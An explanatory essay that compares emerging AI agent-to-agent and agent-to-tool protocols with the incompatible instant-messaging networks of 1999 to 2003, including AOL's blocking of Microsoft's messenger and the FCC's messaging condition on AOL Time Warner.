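# Agent-to-agent protocols and the incompatible instant-messaging networks of the 1990s and 2000s

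## What a closed messaging network is and how AI agents exchange messages

In 2000, a person who used AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), the chat program of the internet provider America Online, could not write to a friend on MSN Messenger, Microsoft's rival program. Yahoo Messenger and ICQ were also separate networks, although AOL had owned ICQ since 1998. The same two friends could, however, email each other whichever companies ran their mailboxes. Email and instant messaging did nearly the same job of sending a short text from one computer to another, but they differed in how companies had set up the networks and whom those companies let in.

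A walled garden is a service whose operator decides which outside programs or users may connect to it. Interoperability is the ability of separately run systems to exchange messages and use what they receive. Both terms are now common in writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf and have begun to exchange messages with programs from other companies. Several writers fear that these agents will end up in closed networks, as instant messaging did in the 1990s and 2000s. How much we can learn from that history depends on exactly what AOL and its rivals closed.

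### The parts of a messaging network

A protocol is the agreed format and order of the messages two programs exchange. AIM's protocol, OSCAR, fixed what the program on a user's computer had to send to log in or deliver a message, and what it received in reply. The program communicated with a server, a computer that AOL ran and that relayed messages to their recipients. Smith (2023), in *Message In A Bottle*, quotes David Auerbach, a former Microsoft developer, who classed OSCAR among the private, undocumented protocols, unlike HTTP, the public protocol for fetching web pages. AOL's servers also held the account directory, which listed user names and who was online, so a programmer who had worked out every detail of OSCAR still needed an AIM account to send anything. Microsoft and Yahoo had their own protocols, servers and account directories. *Instant messaging and presence*, a short history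 of the technology, notes that the three services shared no protocols or formats and so never belonged to one larger system.

People put up with this because of the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Smith recounts that Jeremie Miller, who later created the open messaging protocol Jabber, dropped ICQ when he first tried it because he knew nobody there. He went back about a year later, after people he knew had joined. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this kind of network effect "direct" because the value grows with the number of human participants, and links it to the "winner-take-all" pattern of digital platforms.

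A larger closed network attracts more newcomers because it lets them reach more people. Suppose 100 people chat, 60 on one closed network and 40 on another. They could form 4,950 pairs, but only 1,770 pairs are inside the larger network and 780 inside the smaller, so nearly half of all possible conversations cannot happen. A member of the larger network can reach 59 people, compared with 39 for a member of the smaller one. If the operators connect the two, everyone can reach 99 people and the larger network loses its advantage. As long as they stay separate, a newcomer with friends spread evenly across both will pick the larger and add to its lead. Economists call it tipping when network effects carry one service to lasting dominance. A student who installed AIM in 2000 because the whole dormitory had it made AIM slightly more useful to the next person choosing a network.

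Users could easily get around the problem by running AIM in one window and MSN Messenger in another. Using several competing services at once is called multi-homing, and it makes a market less likely to tip toward one service because newcomers don't have to choose. Trillian and Pidgin made multi-homing more convenient. They were multi-network clients, programs that each logged in to several networks with the user's own account on each.

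Under federation, servers run by different operators pass messages to each other, as email servers do, so a user needs only one address and no extra accounts. AOL tried this with Lotus, IBM's office-software business, and eWeek's *IM Interoperability Hits Entanglements* (2002) reported that both companies were pleased with a server-to-server test. An adapter is software that translates between two protocols or interfaces. Some of Miller's friends wrote their own adapters, which were scripts that got messages from one chat program to another. A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes traffic to log, check or block it. For example, a bank whose traders chatted on AIM might send their messages through its own gateway before they reached AOL.

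### AI agents, tools and other agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or contacting other programs, to complete a task. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* uses Anthropic's shorter definition, "models using tools in a loop". The model receives a request and produces an instruction, such as to search the web. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction, until the task is done. The first example in *AI Protocols* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, is an AI travel agent that compares flights and hotels, makes bookings and adjusts plans.

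Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to move her flight to Oslo from Friday to Saturday. The agent first checks whether she is free by sending her calendar service a request in a fixed format, and the service returns a list of appointments. This is agent-to-tool traffic, because the calendar only runs the function named in the request. The main standard for such traffic is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic started.

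Next the program passes the airline's own agent the task of rebooking the passenger for Saturday, at no more than 80 euros extra. The airline's agent runs on a model and tools that the airline chose. It checks seats and fare rules, and before returning a ticket it may ask the program whether to book a direct evening flight or a morning flight with a stop. The travel program never sees the fare rules. The main standard for this agent-to-agent traffic is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google started for passing tasks between agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) makes the same division between MCP, which covers how agents find and use tools and data, and A2A, which covers how agents from different makers find each other and coordinate tasks that take several turns. O'Reilly uses nearly the same case to explain why A2A exists, saying that an assistant should be able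 to delegate a flight booking without knowing one travel agent's proprietary inner workings.

The two protocols overlap a little, because an airline could also offer "rebook" as a plain MCP tool. Many agents have used neither. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, a Microsoft Research paper, observed that general-purpose agents did much of their work by pointing and clicking on ordinary websites as a person would, and that few public agents offered any interface for other agents. Edwards (December 2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, found that communication and tool access had since largely converged on A2A and MCP. Edwards, who runs two digital identity companies, called identity and delegation (whom an agent acts for, and what that person authorised) the least settled part.

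### Four things that an operator can close

AOL's network was closed in several ways at once. An operator decides separately whether to close the message format, the directory of names, permission to connect, and the record of what was said.

OSCAR was a closed format, whereas A2A and MCP are open ones that anyone may read and implement. Open formats can still leave systems incompatible. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists many open agent protocols, three of which share the abbreviation ACP: IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to programmers' editing software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that companies can also create an unintended barrier by implementing the same standard differently. Still, the format may be the easiest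 of the four to get past. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents can translate between data formats automatically and use interfaces made for humans, which makes adapters far cheaper.

The directory determines who can find whom. On AIM, AOL issued every name, and users who left its network could not take their names with them. Agents face a similar problem. *Agent-OSI* (2026) criticizes most agent systems for tying discovery to one provider's software, and calls for replacing platform-issued names with identifiers that survive a change of provider. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and the AI company Hugging Face launched Agentic Resource Discovery, a standard for finding agents and tools. Branscombe thinks the rush to write such standards makes sense, because whoever controls discovery also influences which services are easy to find,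 or can be found at all.

A technical specification can't give agents permission to communicate, because that depends on their owners' policies. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "unscripted" communication, in which two agents are technically able to deal with each other without a prepared form, from "unrestricted" communication, in which their owners allow it. They give the example of Meta, which in March 2025 gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of Meta's own platforms could reach. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) point out in *Protocols and Power* that an agent using MCP still needs permission from services such as Slack, Gmail or Facebook to read a user's data, and further permission to write, for instance to send an email. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), existing laws and terms of service give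 platforms practically unlimited discretion to block agents. Instant-messaging networks sometimes charged for permission. When Microsoft wanted its office chat server to exchange messages with AIM and Yahoo Messenger as well as its own MSN, it agreed to pay the networks a share of the licence revenue, and eWeek took the deal as a sign that business rather than technology was the obstacle.

The record is the log of what passed between the two ends. AOL's servers handled AIM messages, so AOL could keep or discard them, and outsiders saw only what a user or AOL chose to share. With agents the record has more layers, because the messages are only part of what happened. Turing Post describes A2A as letting agents exchange messages and track work without exposing their private reasoning or internal tools. This protects trade secrets, but it also means a log of the messages will not show why the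 airline's agent refused a refund. Interoperable Context, a joint letter of December 2026 from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion, calls for common formats so that customers can carry documents and instructions from one agent to another. It makes an exception for conversation histories and memories, which users and platforms "may reasonably expect" to keep private.

An open message format does not make the rest of a network open. Email is the usual model of an open system. Anyone may write an email program, and the directory is open too, because the public domain name system tells a sending server where to deliver. But the receiving operator can refuse mail from any server it distrusts, as many do every day, and the messages it accepts are stored in private mailboxes. So when a company announces that its agents "support A2A", it has told its customers about the format,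 but not whether the directory is open, whose messages it will accept or who can access the stored messages.

### Three predictions from the messaging years

If agents follow the course of the messengers, agents on different networks will not be able to reach each other. The travel program will rebook flights with airlines that use the same company's agents and fail with the rest. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) expected roughly this, since developers were building their systems in isolation, and Forrester's *Interoperability Is Key To Unlocking Agentic AI’s Future* described agents as "trapped in walled gardens". The AI companies appear to take the danger seriously. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (November 2026) reported that rivals were working together on protocols for agents. Meanwhile, private users have begun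 to connect their agents inside a single company's product, as AIM users connected with each other. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, cites a user who had his personal agent, Instinct, ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code.

The history also suggests that the largest network gains by refusing to connect, because connecting removes its advantage in reach, as the example of the 60 and the 40 shows. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expects network effects to influence which agent protocols become common standards. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* is optimistic about adapters but acknowledges that market leaders have little incentive to allow exchanges that would weaken their hold on users. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that one company or a few will dominate personal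 agents, though by a different route from AOL's. He points to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can tie an agent to products that people already use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a reason to doubt that incumbents will keep their advantage. Where software can simulate the users a new service lacks, agents can stand in for them at almost no cost, which makes the incumbent's user base less valuable.

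A third prediction is that outsiders, who neither operate nor use the networks, will have to build their tools separately for each network, and that the tools will work only as long as each operator consents. A firm that made chat-archiving software in 2000 had to handle OSCAR, Microsoft's protocol and Yahoo's, and a change to any of the three could break its product. For agents, these tools include safety tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that worms, attacks that copy themselves from one machine to the next, could spread through the channels between agents, and a monitor can catch one only where it can see the traffic. Testing faces the same obstacle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* asks for a permanent test environment in which agents from several organisations interact over long periods and the results are shared with everyone, which no single organisation can set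 up alone.

Writers often compare agents to older closed networks, but they choose different ones. Salesforce picks CompuServe and The Source, early online services that each required their own commands and protocols until the internet's common protocol joined separate networks. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) also recalls the fragmented early internet. Rothschild and colleagues think an agentic walled garden most resembles the app store, which is still closed and still profitable. In *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?*, Battelle (2025) started by comparing OpenAI with Netscape, the browser company that Microsoft overtook in the 1990s, and raised AOL as the alternative. Smith does draw his lesson from instant messaging, but he applies it to the social networks that multiplied after people began to leave Twitter. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) look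 back at household and industrial devices that went online in thousands of disconnected systems, and they describe that fragmentation as a deliberate business model.

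## AOL blocks Microsoft's messenger, 1999

In the summer of 1999 AOL ran the two leading instant-messaging networks, AIM and ICQ. *Open IM-ing inevitable* (Schultz, 1999) reported that AIM had 40 million registered users, who sent more than 430 million messages a day, and that ICQ had another 38 million. Four days later CNNfn's *AOL, MSFT duel on IM-ing* (1999) put AIM at just over 19 million, perhaps because some counts included subscribers to AOL's internet service and others did not. Microsoft had 40 million users of Hotmail, its web email service, but no messaging network.

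David Auerbach was one of the developers who built MSN Messenger, and *Chat Wars*, his 2014 essay for the magazine n+1, is the main inside account of what followed. The team worried about winning over people who already used other chat programs, so it considered having MSN Messenger log in to Microsoft's and AOL's servers at once and show a user's friends from both networks in a single list. Auerbach and his manager expected executives to cut the feature as too dubious, but the executives liked it, he writes in extracts reprinted in istartedsomething's *MSN Messenger and AIM instant messenger war* (2014). Microsoft announced the program on 21 July 1999, promising that users could message people on AIM as well as Hotmail users, and released it the next day.

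### How Microsoft connected without permission

Microsoft had no description of OSCAR, AIM's protocol, so its developers reverse-engineered it. They opened an ordinary AIM account, ran AOL's program, and used a network monitor to record everything that passed between the program and AOL's server. Ernie Smith quotes Auerbach's description of this step.

The recording is just a long string of numbers. Geoff Chappell's *The Allegations* describes how a programmer makes sense of one by watching many sessions, looking for patterns, and inferring what each part of a message means. If the developers sent "hello" and then "goodbye" to the same friend, most of what changed would be the text, and what stayed the same would be the wrapping that AOL's server expected around any text.

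Then they made Messenger wrap each message the same way and send it to AOL's server, which relayed it as if it came from AIM. Users still needed an AIM account and typed its name and password into Microsoft's program. Messenger was thus a multi-network client, like Trillian a little later, and the two companies' servers never exchanged anything.

### Blocks, fixes and a test of genuineness

About 200,000 people downloaded Messenger on its first day, Thursday 22 July. AOL cut them off from AIM that night, according to the Associated Press' *AOL jams messenger service as Microsoft cyberwar heats up*. Microsoft released a revised version late on Friday, and AOL blocked it within hours. By Saturday afternoon Messenger could connect to AIM again, as InternetNews' *Instant Messaging Skirmish Escalates* recounts, but on Sunday Microsoft told its users that AOL had made another change. Microsoft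 released the next version early on Monday, CBS News' *AOL, Microsoft Square Off* reported. By mid-August Robert Graham of the security firm Network Ice had counted 13 changes to AOL's server code, according to InternetNews' *Messenger Wars Continue Between Microsoft, AOL*.

To block Messenger, AOL had to tell it apart from AIM. Slashdot's *David Auerbach Explains the Inside Baseball of MSN Messenger vs. AIM* quotes Auerbach as saying that AOL could not detect Messenger as long as it sent exactly what AIM would have sent. But AOL's engineers had written AIM and knew how it responded to obscure messages that ordinary chatting would never produce. The server could send one of these and refuse any program that responded differently. Auerbach would then compare the two programs again, copy the difference and try to release an update the same day. At one point AOL exempted anyone logging on from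 Microsoft's headquarters from the block, so Messenger worked for its developers while all their users got an error message. The developers took an hour or two to realise why.

In August AOL introduced a test that was much harder to copy. AIM contained a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong message spill into other parts of a program's memory, where the computer may run it as instructions. The security expert Richard M. Smith explained in *Update on the AOL buffer overflow exploit* (1999) that AOL's servers had begun sending such a message at login. A genuine copy of AIM ran the instructions and returned a secret response, and AOL disconnected any program that did not.

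In *America Online Exploits Bug In Own Software*, Chappell (1999) confirmed the flaw by examining AIM's code and called AOL's method "a test of genuineness". Copies of AIM with the flaw were already on people's computers and could pass without an upgrade. But Microsoft had to write the response into a new version of Messenger and get its users to install it. The method also required AOL to leave a security hole it knew about in its customers' software.

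An attempt from inside Microsoft to publicize the flaw embarrassed the company. Auerbach recalls that somebody there reasoned that if the press heard about the flaw, AOL would have to fix it and would lose its test. Richard Smith then received an email about the flaw from "Phil Bucking", supposedly an independent consultant, and traced it to a computer at Microsoft. The company later reprimanded an employee, according to InternetNews' *Truce May Be Near in Instant Messaging Wars*. Tricia Primrose of AOL called the affair "a fake story about a fake e-mail about a fake issue". But the flaw was real, and Chappell found it again in the new version of AIM that AOL released on 24 August.

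Accounts differ on whether Microsoft ever got past this test. Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014), summarising Auerbach, says the contest ended in August because Microsoft could not work around it. Richard Smith wrote on 23 August that Microsoft had passed it within a few days without copying the flaw. Both could be right, since AOL could, as Smith also noted, send new instructions requiring a new response whenever it liked. To answer all of them, Messenger would have had to run whatever AOL sent, and so would have had the same flaw.

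Microsoft gave more or less this reason on 17 November 1999, when it released Messenger 2.0 without the AIM feature. Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing director, said that further updates would put Microsoft's own users at similar risk. The explanation conveniently blamed AOL, but it fits what Smith and Chappell had found. Messenger had gained 4.5 million active users in under four months, which Microsoft said was 30 percent of AIM's active users. That implies AIM had about 15 million active users, far fewer than its registered total. Mehdi did not say how many people had used the AIM feature, so it is hard to know how much AOL's blocking held Messenger back.

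### The industry letter and AOL's defence

On 29 July, a week after the launch, Microsoft, Yahoo, AT&T, Excite@Home, Infoseek, Prodigy, Activerse and Tribal Voice wrote to Steve Case, AOL's chief executive. The full text is in Microsoft's *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging* (1999). The companies asked AOL to join them in developing a common messaging standard at the IETF and, in the meantime, to stop blocking other companies' programs and let them connect to ICQ as well. They asked Case to imagine a telephone company whose customers could not call anyone else's, or AOL members who could email only each other.

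AOL said it wanted a standard too. It had formed its own advisory group, with Sun, Novell, RealNetworks and Apple's Steve Jobs, and CNNfn reported that AOL invited Microsoft to join. Microsoft complained that AOL had declined to take part when the industry first brought a proposal to the IETF in 1997. Vijay Saraswat, who chaired the IETF's work on the standard, said in InternetNews' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* (1999) that the IETF "is not a police force", so even a finished standard would not have obliged AOL to connect.

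AOL intended to keep blocking Messenger until a standard existed, and its best argument was about passwords. AOL warned users on its screens never to give out their passwords, but Microsoft's program prompted users for them. In a statement of 6 August 1999, Microsoft answered that Messenger sent the password straight to AOL's servers and never to Microsoft's. That may well have been true, but users had only Microsoft's word for it. People who get used to typing one company's password into another company's software are also easier to trick. In August, InternetNews also reported that a bug in Microsoft's software let anyone sitting at a user's computer open that person's Messenger account.

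AOL's objection is less convincing because AOL applied it unevenly. Microsoft pointed out that Sametime Connect, a chat program from AOL's partner Lotus, asked for an AIM name and password in the same way. AOL's use of the buffer overflow also makes it hard to believe that it put customers' security first.

AOL also complained that Messenger drained its network and system resources, and its spokeswoman Ann Brackbill called Microsoft's access "akin to hacking". Microsoft replied that people were logging in with accounts AOL had given them, and that the same accounts sent the same messages whichever program they used. This was a fair answer for people who already used AIM, but a weaker one for newcomers, because Messenger also invited people without an AIM account to open one. AOL then had to carry their messages while they looked at Microsoft's window. Analysts saw the dispute as partly a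 contest for web traffic that the companies could use to sell advertising.

In June 2000 AOL added a broader argument in answer to questions from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. Its lawyers wrote that users would not suffer from spam and emailed viruses if the designers of email had been as careful as AOL. InternetNews reported the filing in *AOL: Instant Messaging Interoperability is a Non-Issue*. The comparison is a reasonable warning about federation, but it does little to justify the 1999 blocks, since everyone who reached AIM through Messenger had an AIM account that AOL could have suspended for spamming.

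Jonathan Penn, an analyst at Giga Information Group, thought privacy had little to do with the blocking and told Schultz that AOL was making "a market share maneuver". The same could be said of Microsoft, which had far more to gain from a connection. By mid-August, Messenger had about 1.3 million users and AIM had 43 million registered users. If nobody had accounts on both, connecting them would have let each Messenger user reach about 34 times as many people, and each AIM user only 3 percent more. Many people did have accounts on both, so the real gains would have been smaller, but still overwhelmingly Microsoft's.

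Neither company had much of a record on openness. The Christian Science Monitor's *High-stakes instant-message battle* observed that no one had supported open standards less than Microsoft, while AOL was in court and in Congress demanding that cable companies open their lines to rival internet providers. Microsoft did publish Messenger's protocol in August 1999, though as a newcomer it had little to lose by doing so. *MSN Messenger Service 1.0 Protocol* (Movva and Lai, 1999) describes a design in which a program reaches other users through a notification server and a switchboard server. Whoever ran those servers could still turn a program away. Messenger also did not connect to Yahoo's network, although Yahoo had signed the same letter.

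### Licences for partners, blocks for everyone else

AOL did make deals with some companies. On 23 July, the day after Messenger's launch, it wrote to Microsoft that it would block the program and proposed a "business arrangement" instead, which Microsoft refused. Soon afterwards, two internet providers, EarthLink and MindSpring, agreed to distribute a co-branded version of AIM to their customers, according to InternetNews' *EarthLink, MindSpring to Distribute AOL Instant Messenger*. The deals made AIM available to up to 2.5 million subscribers. InternetNews' *AOL Updates Instant Messenger* (1999) lists Apple, Novell and the internet provider Juno among the other new partners, and Lotus and RealNetworks among the existing ones.

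By June 2000 AOL had signed more than a dozen such licences and told the FCC that it charged no royalties for them. EarthLink's customers joined AIM itself, so each co-branding deal made AOL's network larger. An internet provider with no messenger of its own lost nothing by agreeing, but a company trying to build a rival network would have been adding users to AOL's network instead.

AOL's refusal to admit other companies' programs was clearest in the case of Prodigy, an online service. Prodigy had built its messenger on TOC, a second, simpler protocol for connecting to AIM that AOL had published for outside use. Prodigy had no need to reverse-engineer anything and did not disguise its program, but AOL blocked it after two months. Bill Kirkner, Prodigy's chief technology officer, said AOL had told him that its most senior executives had decided to allow no access except through AOL's own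 program. AOL later blocked the entertainment site iCAST, which also used a protocol that AOL had published in 1998, according to InternetNews' *iCAST Latest Victim of AOL's Messaging Skirmish*. In 2001 the FCC found that AOL had consistently blocked others' efforts to connect while committing itself to interoperability in principle.

Prodigy lost its connection even though AOL had given it the format, and Microsoft repeatedly connected after working out the format itself. The obstacle for both was that AOL refused them permission. AOL could enforce this refusal technically because it controlled both AIM and the servers, and could change overnight how the two communicated. Each change made outsiders' knowledge of the format obsolete.

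*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* expresses the hope that AI agents will open closed networks by making adapters easy to build. Adapters already took Microsoft little work in 1999, when a small team could often repair one within a day. Faster repairs would have shortened the interruptions, but AOL could still have caused new ones whenever it chose.

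## The US messaging condition on AOL Time Warner, 2001 to 2003

The companies that AOL shut out could not make it connect with them. In January 2000, however, AOL agreed to merge with Time Warner, which owned magazines, film and music libraries, CNN and the second-largest group of cable television systems in the United States. The cable systems used radio licences, which AOL could take over only if the FCC found that the transfer served the public interest. AOL's smaller rivals iCAST and Tribal Voice asked the FCC to make AOL open its messaging network as a condition of approval.

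The FCC approved the merger in January 2001 with a condition about messaging, and removed the condition in the summer of 2003. During that period, a research firm counted the users of AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo every month. Those counts allow an unusually direct test of the idea that network effects lead the largest network to dominate its market.

### The names and presence database

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) starts its reasoning from what the agency called a "names and presence database", a directory of users' accounts and who was online. A service could deliver messages only to the people listed in this database. IT World Canada reported that William Kennard, the FCC's chairman, compared it to a system of phone numbers that every messaging company needs to use.

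The FCC called the database an essential input for text messaging and for many of the live services it expected on fast connections, such as video calls. AOL replied that any company with a long customer list, such as Sears or American Express, could build one. The FCC thought a customer list was only a starting point, because tens of millions of those customers would each have to install a program, choose a name and find their friends on the new service before it could rival AOL's.

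Michael Powell, a commissioner who dissented from this part of the decision, did not consider the database scarce. He argued that the software was simple and that AOL held no patent that kept others from writing it, and he could imagine Citibank or Amazon offering messaging to their customers. Events in 2000 supported each side in part. iCAST and Tribal Voice had closed by November, while Microsoft and Yahoo had each gained about 10 million users in little more than a year. A company could apparently build such a database quickly if it already had a huge audience for something else.

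### Why the FCC expected AOL to pull ahead

*Exploring Network Economics* (2011) traces the economic theory of network effects to a 1985 paper by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro. They showed that a market with network effects can settle into more than one outcome, and that consumers' expectations strongly influence which. If new students expect everyone at their university to use AIM, they install AIM and the expectation comes true. The same would happen if they all expected Yahoo. In another possible outcome, the companies adopt a common standard, and the choice of program no longer limits whom people can reach.

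The theory therefore allows for tipping but does not predict it in every market. *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2001 paper on the antitrust case, uses the milder phrase "winner-take-most" for markets with strong network effects where companies choose their own technical standards.

The FCC's own argument was that refusing to connect hurts a company whose network is the same size as its rivals' but helps one whose network has most of the users. If three networks each have a third of all users and only two of them connect, the third network's customers can reach a third of all users, while everyone else can reach two thirds. Customers leave the third network until the company agrees to connect. But a network with 61.5 percent of users, AOL's share in December 2000, reaches more people than its rivals even if they all connect with each other. Like the network of 60 people in the earlier example,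 it keeps that advantage by refusing to connect.

*Separate Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani* says that AOL had followed exactly this strategy and concludes that the market had already tipped. It cites as precedents VHS, which beat Betamax in home video in the mid-1980s, and the Bell telephone companies, which shortly before 1910 pulled decisively ahead of the independent companies they refused to connect.

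The majority was more cautious. It found AOL dominant, with more users than all its rivals combined, but declined to say whether the market had tipped. It added that in one-to-one messaging a network's strength may grow with the square of its share, because the number of possible pairs of users does. A network with three times as many users as another would then be nine times as strong.

Powell's best objection applies to this measure. He thought of messaging as an "intimate" tool that people used with a fairly short list of friends. A newcomer whose five closest friends all use Yahoo gains little from AOL's millions of strangers, and a group of friends can agree to switch. The FCC answered that friends rarely have identical lists, so any group that moved would leave someone behind. That is true, but people who switch can keep the old program to reach a friend who stayed.

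The FCC's forecast was mainly about services that barely existed. It expected AOL to add video to its existing program, so that the first people with video could still send text to everyone else on AOL, which no rival could offer. The merger would add Time Warner's cable lines, the 1.1 million subscribers of its fast internet service Road Runner, and a stock of films and news clips to send. AOL could also slow down rivals' video on those lines. The FCC wrote that these assets together might put the merged company in a position of "unassailable dominance".

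Gerald Faulhaber, the FCC's chief economist during the review, explains in *Network effects and merger analysis* (2002) that the condition rested on the possibility that AOL would combine its existing network effects with the merger's assets to gain power in a future market. He called it controversial and "a new departure in antitrust analysis". AOL had disputed the premise throughout. In *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation*, Ross (2000) dismissed on the company's behalf the "still-unsupported claim" that the messaging market had tipped.

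### What the condition prohibited

The FCC prohibited only streaming video, whether live calls or recorded clips, that used the names and presence database and travelled over the merged company's own broadband lines. AOL could keep text messaging on AIM and ICQ closed, and it could keep the features it already offered in AIM 4.3 and ICQ 2000b. Faulhaber's summary, that the FCC "mandated interoperability" for future generations of AOL's messaging, is a little too strong, because AOL could comply by never offering the video.

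If AOL wanted to offer video, it had three ways to get the ban lifted. The first was to adopt a standard, issued by the IETF or another recognised standards body, for connecting its servers with those of other companies. Other companies' users would then have to be able to find AOL's users, and see who was online, as easily as AOL's own users could. AOL would also have to carry outsiders' messages as quickly as its own. Connecting the servers in this way would have been federation, which Microsoft's program had not attempted in 1999.

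AOL's second option was to sign a contract with a significant competitor, or a company likely to become one, before it launched the video service. It would then have 180 days to sign two more contracts on the same technical terms, and would have to negotiate in good faith with any other messaging provider that asked.

AOL could also petition the FCC to remove the condition on the grounds that circumstances had changed. If it relied on market shares, it had to show that it had not been dominant for at least four months in a row. The FCC required "clear and convincing evidence" for any of the three options. It also asked for a progress report on interoperability every 180 days, and its list of filings includes one from July 2001. The condition would expire after five years even if AOL did nothing.

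The FCC kept the condition narrow because it wanted to address only harms that the merger would cause, and AOL had won its text users before the merger. Susan Ness, who voted for the condition, admitted that it might be "of limited consequence", since AOL might never launch the product. Powell accused his colleagues of inventing a product that needed assets from both companies so that they could call the problem merger-specific. Tristani had wanted AOL to publish its protocols and connect by a fixed date. European regulators also reviewed the merger but set no messaging condition. According to *Instant Messaging on the Internet* (Seifert, 2002), they judged AOL's position there far weaker.

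The FCC had also made AOL's release from the condition depend partly on other companies. The IETF had not agreed on a standard, and AOL could not sign a contract unless a competitor agreed to it. By 2003 Microsoft and Yahoo both offered video chat, and Powell pointed out that they had little reason to sign a contract that would let AOL compete with them. AOL could have looked for smaller partners, since the FCC would also accept contracts with potential competitors, but those companies had fewer users to connect.

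### Three years of market shares

AOL Time Warner chose the third option and petitioned the FCC in April 2003. Its evidence came from comScore Media Metrix, which estimated the number of users from a sample of households. The shares below combine AOL's services and compare them only with Microsoft's and Yahoo's.

| Period | AOL | Microsoft | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% | – | – |
| March 2000 | 75.3% | 10.7% | 14.0% |
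| December 2000 | 61.5% | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| November 2002 to February 2003, average | 58.5% | 22.2% | 19.3% |

AOL's share in February 2003 alone was also 58.5 percent. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) dates the rivals' earlier shares to October 2000, but this must be a mistake, because those shares add up to 100 percent only when combined with AOL's figure for March.

Between October 2002 and February 2003, AOL's users fell by 2 percent to 51 million, while Microsoft's rose by 10 percent to 19.4 million and Yahoo's by 4 percent to 16.8 million. Ness had explained in 2001 that in a tipping market the smaller services lose customers, on balance, to the largest one. If the market had been tipping, AOL's share, or at least its number of users, should have risen as the market grew. Five months is a short period, but the longer record also suggests that the market was not tipping.

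The figure of 100 percent in June 1999 makes AOL's fall look more dramatic than it was. According to the account the FCC accepted, AOL's two services had no significant competitor until Yahoo launched its messenger that month and Microsoft followed in July, so any successful entry would have reduced AOL's share. The later fall from 75.3 to 61.5 percent in only nine months is better evidence against tipping, because by then people could choose among three established companies and AOL had by far the most users.

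That decline also came before the condition took effect, so the condition cannot have caused it. But the prospect of government action may have contributed. In 2001 the FCC suggested that some companies had entered the market because they expected that AOL would have to connect with them.

The slow decline in AOL's share after December 2000 is harder to interpret because Media Metrix changed its method in October 2002. It had previously counted anyone who had a messaging window active during the month. Now it counted only people who had sent or received a message, and it included more users outside the home. AOL's share had fallen to 52.9 percent by September 2002 under the old method, but was 60.7 percent a month later under the new one. The drop from 61.5 percent in 2000 to 58.5 percent in 2003 therefore probably understates AOL's loss of share.

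### How many users could reach each other

Market shares also give a rough idea of how many people could write to each other. If everyone used only one network, the chance that two randomly chosen users were both on AOL would be 0.585 × 0.585, or about 34 percent. The chance would be about 5 percent for Microsoft's network and about 4 percent for Yahoo's. In total, 43 percent of pairs would have shared a network, and the other 57 percent would have had none in common.

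Friends are more likely than random pairs to choose the same network, so probably far more than 43 percent of the people who wanted to talk could do so. But the calculation treats AOL's services as one network, and Seifert reported in 2002 that AIM and ICQ users still could not write to each other, except in a test AOL had run. He also gives user numbers for 2000: 21.5 million for AIM, 9.1 million for ICQ, 10.6 million for Yahoo and 10.3 million for Microsoft. If each person had used only one of the four, 29 percent of pairs would have shared a network.

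AOL's share is higher when measured by people instead of accounts, because some people use more than one service (multi-homing). The research firm Forrester found in 2003 that 20 percent of AOL users also had another messaging service. In an example with 1,000 accounts, 585 are with AOL, 222 with Microsoft and 193 with Yahoo. If a fifth of the AOL users, 117 people, also hold one of the other accounts, the 1,000 accounts belong to 883 people. AOL then reaches 66 percent of those people, Microsoft 25 percent and Yahoo 22 percent.

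The squares of these larger shares add up to 55 percent. This counts some pairs twice, because two people who both use AOL and Yahoo share two networks. Removing the duplicates leaves 54 percent if the 117 people are split evenly between Microsoft and Yahoo. If all 117 used all three networks, the total would be 68 percent. Multi-homing by a fifth of AOL's users would have joined many of the separated pairs, but at least 32 percent of all pairs would still have had no network in common. The calculation leaves out people who used Microsoft and Yahoo but not AOL. Including them would somewhat raise the share of pairs with a network in common.

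### The dispute over the evidence

BellSouth, a regional telephone company, used the same Forrester survey to argue against AOL's petition. It said many of Microsoft's and Yahoo's users were AOL users who had opened a second account because AOL would not connect its network to theirs, and that counting these people again inflated the rivals' shares. BellSouth thought they made up at least half of those shares. That estimate looks too high, because the fifth of AOL's 51 million users who also used a rival came to about 10 million people, or 28 percent of the two rivals' combined 36 million users. For their accounts to make up half of that total, nearly four in five of them would have had to use both rivals.

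Still, BellSouth was right that AOL reached a larger share of people than of accounts, 66 percent rather than 58.5 in the example above. This would explain the rivals' growth only if double use was also growing. Powell had cited a finding from 2000 that about a third of AIM's home users also used a competing program. The two surveys measured different things, but their results do not suggest that double use increased.

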